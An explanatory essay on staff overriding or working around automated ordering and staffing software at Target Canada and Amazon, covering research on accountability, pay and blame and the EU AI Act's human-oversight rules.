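Target judged its business analysts, many of them just out of university, on the percentage of their products that were in stock. Analysts with a low figure got a phone call from a vice-president. The analysts also controlled a switch for automatic replenishment, which told the warehouses to ship more of a product when a store ran out. With the switch off, the system no longer reported the product as out of stock. If 30 of an analyst's 100 products were missing and the analyst switched off 20 of them, the report showed only 10 missing,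 and the warehouses got no signal to send the other 20.

A small group of employees discovered this in 2014, while investigating why shelves were missing products that head office thought were in stock. The new head of Target Canada ordered the function fully switched on, and the in-stock figures proved very low. A team then built a tool that recorded when anyone turned the switch on or off and checked whether they had a legitimate reason, such as a seasonal product. For some products, analysts lost access to the switch.

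Two people involved in the discovery told Castaldo that some of it may have been human error, since the software was new to everyone. The switch also did not cause the company's failure. Investigators had estimated in 2012 that the product data were accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. Target Canada's first president had himself turned off automatic replenishment in the three test stores because the data were so poor. Turning it off was a sensible precaution in those stores but a way to avoid a phone call in the other case, so the chain needed to record the reason as well as the setting.

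### Amazon's retail buyers

Amazon restricted overrides in stages. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's products to buy, where to store them and what to pay. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, explains how software took over much of that work.

In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether people needed to make these decisions. Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only now and then. Each time the machine-learning team had a new formula, it replayed the previous year's orders and compared the results with what Amazon's staff had achieved. Once the predictions were good enough, vendor managers could see them in their ordering tools and take them into account.

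In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel". Senior management set high targets for the percentage of decisions made without human intervention, discouraged manual changes, and required the executives who ran whole product categories to approve some of them. Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) reports that managers could easily override the software at first, for example by raising an order when a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the push to automate made people reluctant to override.

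Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was the better model. She also told Kantrowitz that management took away the freedom to plan orders for big holidays, which she saw as a buyer's job. Neither account includes a figure for what overrides earned or lost. Fewer overrides, and so a higher untouched share, could mean that the forecasts had improved, but could also mean that buyers had stopped reporting advertising campaigns because the justification was too much trouble.

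Amazon found another way to collect some of what its buyers knew. Brands that wanted to run a short promotion used to call their vendor manager. About two years before the Bloomberg report, they began entering the offer in an online portal, which decided whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy. A company that gets information directly from suppliers loses less when its staff stop overriding the system.

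Amazon has said publicly that the programme was meant to automate tasks so that people could move to building new products, not to eliminate jobs. Not all staff understood it that way. One former employee told Kantrowitz that they had asked in a meeting whether the team was working itself out of a job, and that the presenter eventually conceded the programme would reduce human involvement. People who expect their work to be automated have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves.

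### The 2026 warehouse pilot

Amazon has met more open resistance in its warehouses. Citing internal documents and chat messages, Business Insider reported in July 2026 that managers were bypassing software that sets how many people work in each area. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of that report, describes three linked systems. DOPLERS calculates how many people each area needs, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station records where support staff have signed in.

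According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Amazon's load-balancing tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Amazon's documents include projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes both figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

Some managers wanted to keep more people than the software recommended, either to protect their area's output or because they thought the work required it. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* also reports their specific complaints, most of which a company could check.

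| Managers' complaint | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The software cuts staff after a brief dip in parcels | Compare the volume at the time of the cut with the volume 15 minutes later |
| It takes people away from urgent work | Count late parcels in the areas that lost people |
| Parcels circle the building instead of going through first time | Count repeat passes with and without automatic moves |
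| Workers can't take new tasks while the systems synchronise | Record the minutes between one assignment and the next |
| It ignores differences between workers | Compare expected and actual output when the same number of people, but different ones, do a job |

The complaint about brief dips is plausible because the software checks every three minutes, or 160 times in an eight-hour shift. If it misclassified a random dip as a real one in only 5% of those checks, it would recommend eight unnecessary moves per shift.

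Managers sometimes worked around the system instead of overriding it openly. Amazon acknowledges in its documents that some warehouses had more staff than planned, "hid" hours by editing time records, or used loopholes in the software. Other managers asked for the controls to be switched off. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed to pause it within minutes.

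Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software, and they made fewer manual interventions a measure of success for 2026. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that roadmaps named "hard enforcement" as the goal for the year.

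Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the technology in a small number of American warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. It added that the quoted views came partly from an early planning document, and that the chat channel included a few managers whose feedback the pilot was meant to collect. Both Amazon's statements and the documents may be accurate, since a company can leave decisions with managers during a pilot and plan to restrict them later. In August, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described stricter controls as a plan whose results nobody could yet know.

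### Whether enforcement is needed to measure accuracy

One of the documents argues that Amazon cannot meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless it enforces the algorithm's recommendations. This has some merit, since an override usually prevents anyone from seeing what the recommendation would have achieved.

Hidden hours make the problem worse than an open override would. Suppose the software assigns ten people to an area, the manager adds two without recording them, and the twelve process 2,400 parcels. The record shows 240 parcels per person, when the true figure is 200. If the software learns from that record, it will assign 15 people the next time 3,600 parcels are due, although the work needs 18. The manager then has even more reason to hide hours. Punishing recorded overrides encourages this, because unrecorded ones carry no penalty until someone finds them.

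But if the software's recommendations are always enforced, nobody learns what the managers' changes would have achieved. Enforcing some recommendations at random provides evidence on both. In a warehouse, whole shifts should be randomized, because moving a worker out of one area changes the workload in another. Enforcing the recommendations in one shift out of five would allow a fair comparison and leave managers in control of the other four.

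Managers need a way to stop an enforced shift that is going badly, and the analyst must not drop the stopped shifts from the results. Suppose the company enforces 20 shifts. In 16 of them, output is 5% above the normal level. In the other four, parcels pile up, the manager has enforcement switched off, and output ends up 30% below normal. Leaving those four out suggests a gain of 5%. Including them gives

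(16 × 5 − 4 × 30) / 20 = −2%

If a pilot pauses enforcement whenever a manager objects, and its results include only the shifts when enforcement was active, those results will overstate how well the software works.

If the full comparison favours the software, enforcement may be justified for the kinds of decision that the test covered.

### Holding people accountable

Accountability here means expecting to have to explain one's decisions to others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the original flight-simulator experiment, tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They again gave students an imperfect automated aid, but made some of them accountable for a particular aspect of their work. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response times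 or for the separate tracking task did not have this benefit.

If the same holds in shops, asking managers to explain slow approvals or low adherence will not make them check more carefully. For that, they would have to be held accountable for whether their orders were right, including the orders they accepted.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment, in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except among those the researchers had made accountable, where there was no such difference.

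Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In a 1998 experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not it was imposed, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the result does not show that a company can make people feel accountable. The experiment does suggest that one more sign-off box will change little for experienced managers who already know they are responsible for the store.

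#### Pay

Paying for results is another way to make people care about accuracy. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the prices of Airbnb lodgings. Participants received a fixed sum, pay based on their accuracy, or pay based on their rank against others. Both kinds of performance pay led people to spend more time on the task and rely more on the algorithm's advice.

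The incentives did not reduce performance in the experiment, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which covers the version published in 2025. The researchers had reason to expect that they would. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, a summary of the same experiment, cites studies from 1986 and 1990 in which payment seemed to make people put unproductive effort into their own judgment instead of using an algorithm.

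More reliance is good when the algorithm has better information than the person, as it presumably did about strangers' lodgings. A store manager paid for results should sometimes rely on the system less, because the manager has seen an empty shelf that the system may not have recorded. Paying for adherence would reward the manager for accepting the system's order even then. Paying for results does not guarantee adherence, as Zara found with managers whose bonuses depended on revenue.

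Greiner and colleagues also found that people used the advice more when the researchers described the algorithm as incorporating human expertise, especially when their pay was fixed. A chain can truthfully describe its forecasts this way if they use events that managers have flagged. Showing people their own results may also increase use. The special-issue introduction describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) with 754 managers who could let an algorithm make hiring decisions. Feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who did so from 34% to 50%, apparently because many had been overconfident.

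### Who takes the blame

A manager deciding whether to override also considers who will be blamed if the decision goes wrong. The manager can blame the system for an accepted order that fails, but the log records a failed override under the manager's name. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that people may leave a recommendation alone because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves correct.

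Suppose a failed override brings the manager four times as much blame as a successful one brings credit. By the break-even rule, overriding is worth the personal risk only when the chance that it is corrective exceeds 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%. For the chain in the ledger, a chance of about 14% is enough. Between those two thresholds, the manager has reason to avoid overrides that the company should want.

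Managers may value this protection for its own sake. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch concluded that managers take advice from people and algorithms more to share responsibility than to be accurate. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, an article mainly about military systems, warns that accountability can erode if software weakens its users' sense of responsibility.

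Companies can misuse the arrangement in the other direction, by shifting blame onto the user. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a company blames a store manager for missing a wrong case size when the manager had three seconds to check each order line, it protects whoever entered the data and whoever set the deadline.

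A fairer review starts from what the person could have known and done at the time:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A manager accepted a wrong order, with the evidence at hand and time to look | The manager |
| A manager accepted a wrong order that nothing in the store could have exposed | The system's owner |
| A manager had no time to check | Whoever set the workload |
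| An override based on a real event turned out badly | Nobody, if the decision was reasonable |
| A manager keeps making the same harmful override after feedback | The manager |
| A planner refused a sound override or answered too late | The planner, or whoever wrote the approval rule |
| An enforced recommendation failed | The executive who chose to enforce it |

The reviewer should draw both accepted and overridden recommendations at random from the log. If reviews begin only after a complaint about an override, managers will learn that accepting a recommendation is safe.

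#### When the power to override exists only on paper

The European Union's paper describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

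The official procedure gave the impression that a person made each decision. The paper advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should assume that the system is effectively deciding and supervise it accordingly. It proposes safeguards including enough time for review, regular audits and checks on samples of decisions. The paper offers practical advice on oversight and does not interpret the law.

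### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
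- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 14 has no matching clause about people who override sound recommendations, and neither article sets an acceptable override rate.

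Annex III of the Act lists staffing systems as high-risk when they are used to make decisions affecting the terms of work relationships, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. Software that gives the heaviest work to whoever scanned the most parcels last week fits that description. Software that forecasts how many people a packing line needs, without choosing them, generally does not. A tool that builds rosters from availability and contracts is harder to classify, because the hours it assigns can affect people's terms of work.

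The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles individuals. This makes it harder to address the Amazon managers' complaint about differences between workers. One manager asked whether the software accounted for a tall, heavy man being better at chasing parcels than a small woman of 67. In Europe, adding that kind of information would make a staffing tool much more likely to count as high-risk, and using age or sex could also break discrimination law.

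Ordinary replenishment is not on the list. Ordering 24 jars of sauce is not a decision about a person's job, education, credit or legal rights, however sophisticated the forecast. A simple formula that follows only rules written by people may not even meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The same software could still come within the Act if the company used the ordering records to rate managers automatically.

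The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment. From that date, hard enforcement of a high-risk staffing system would have to leave someone with the power to override it. Article 14 does not require that person to be the shift manager, but someone at a distant head office would struggle to step in when a line stops at 3 a.m.

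The Platform Work Directive goes further in protecting people who override automated decisions. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, a platform must have enough people to oversee its automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing that job. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

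Most shops and warehouses are not labour platforms, so the directive does not cover them. They can still adopt the same protection in their override protocol, for example by keeping a manager's override rate out of appraisals and bonuses and promising not to discipline anyone for an honestly recorded override.
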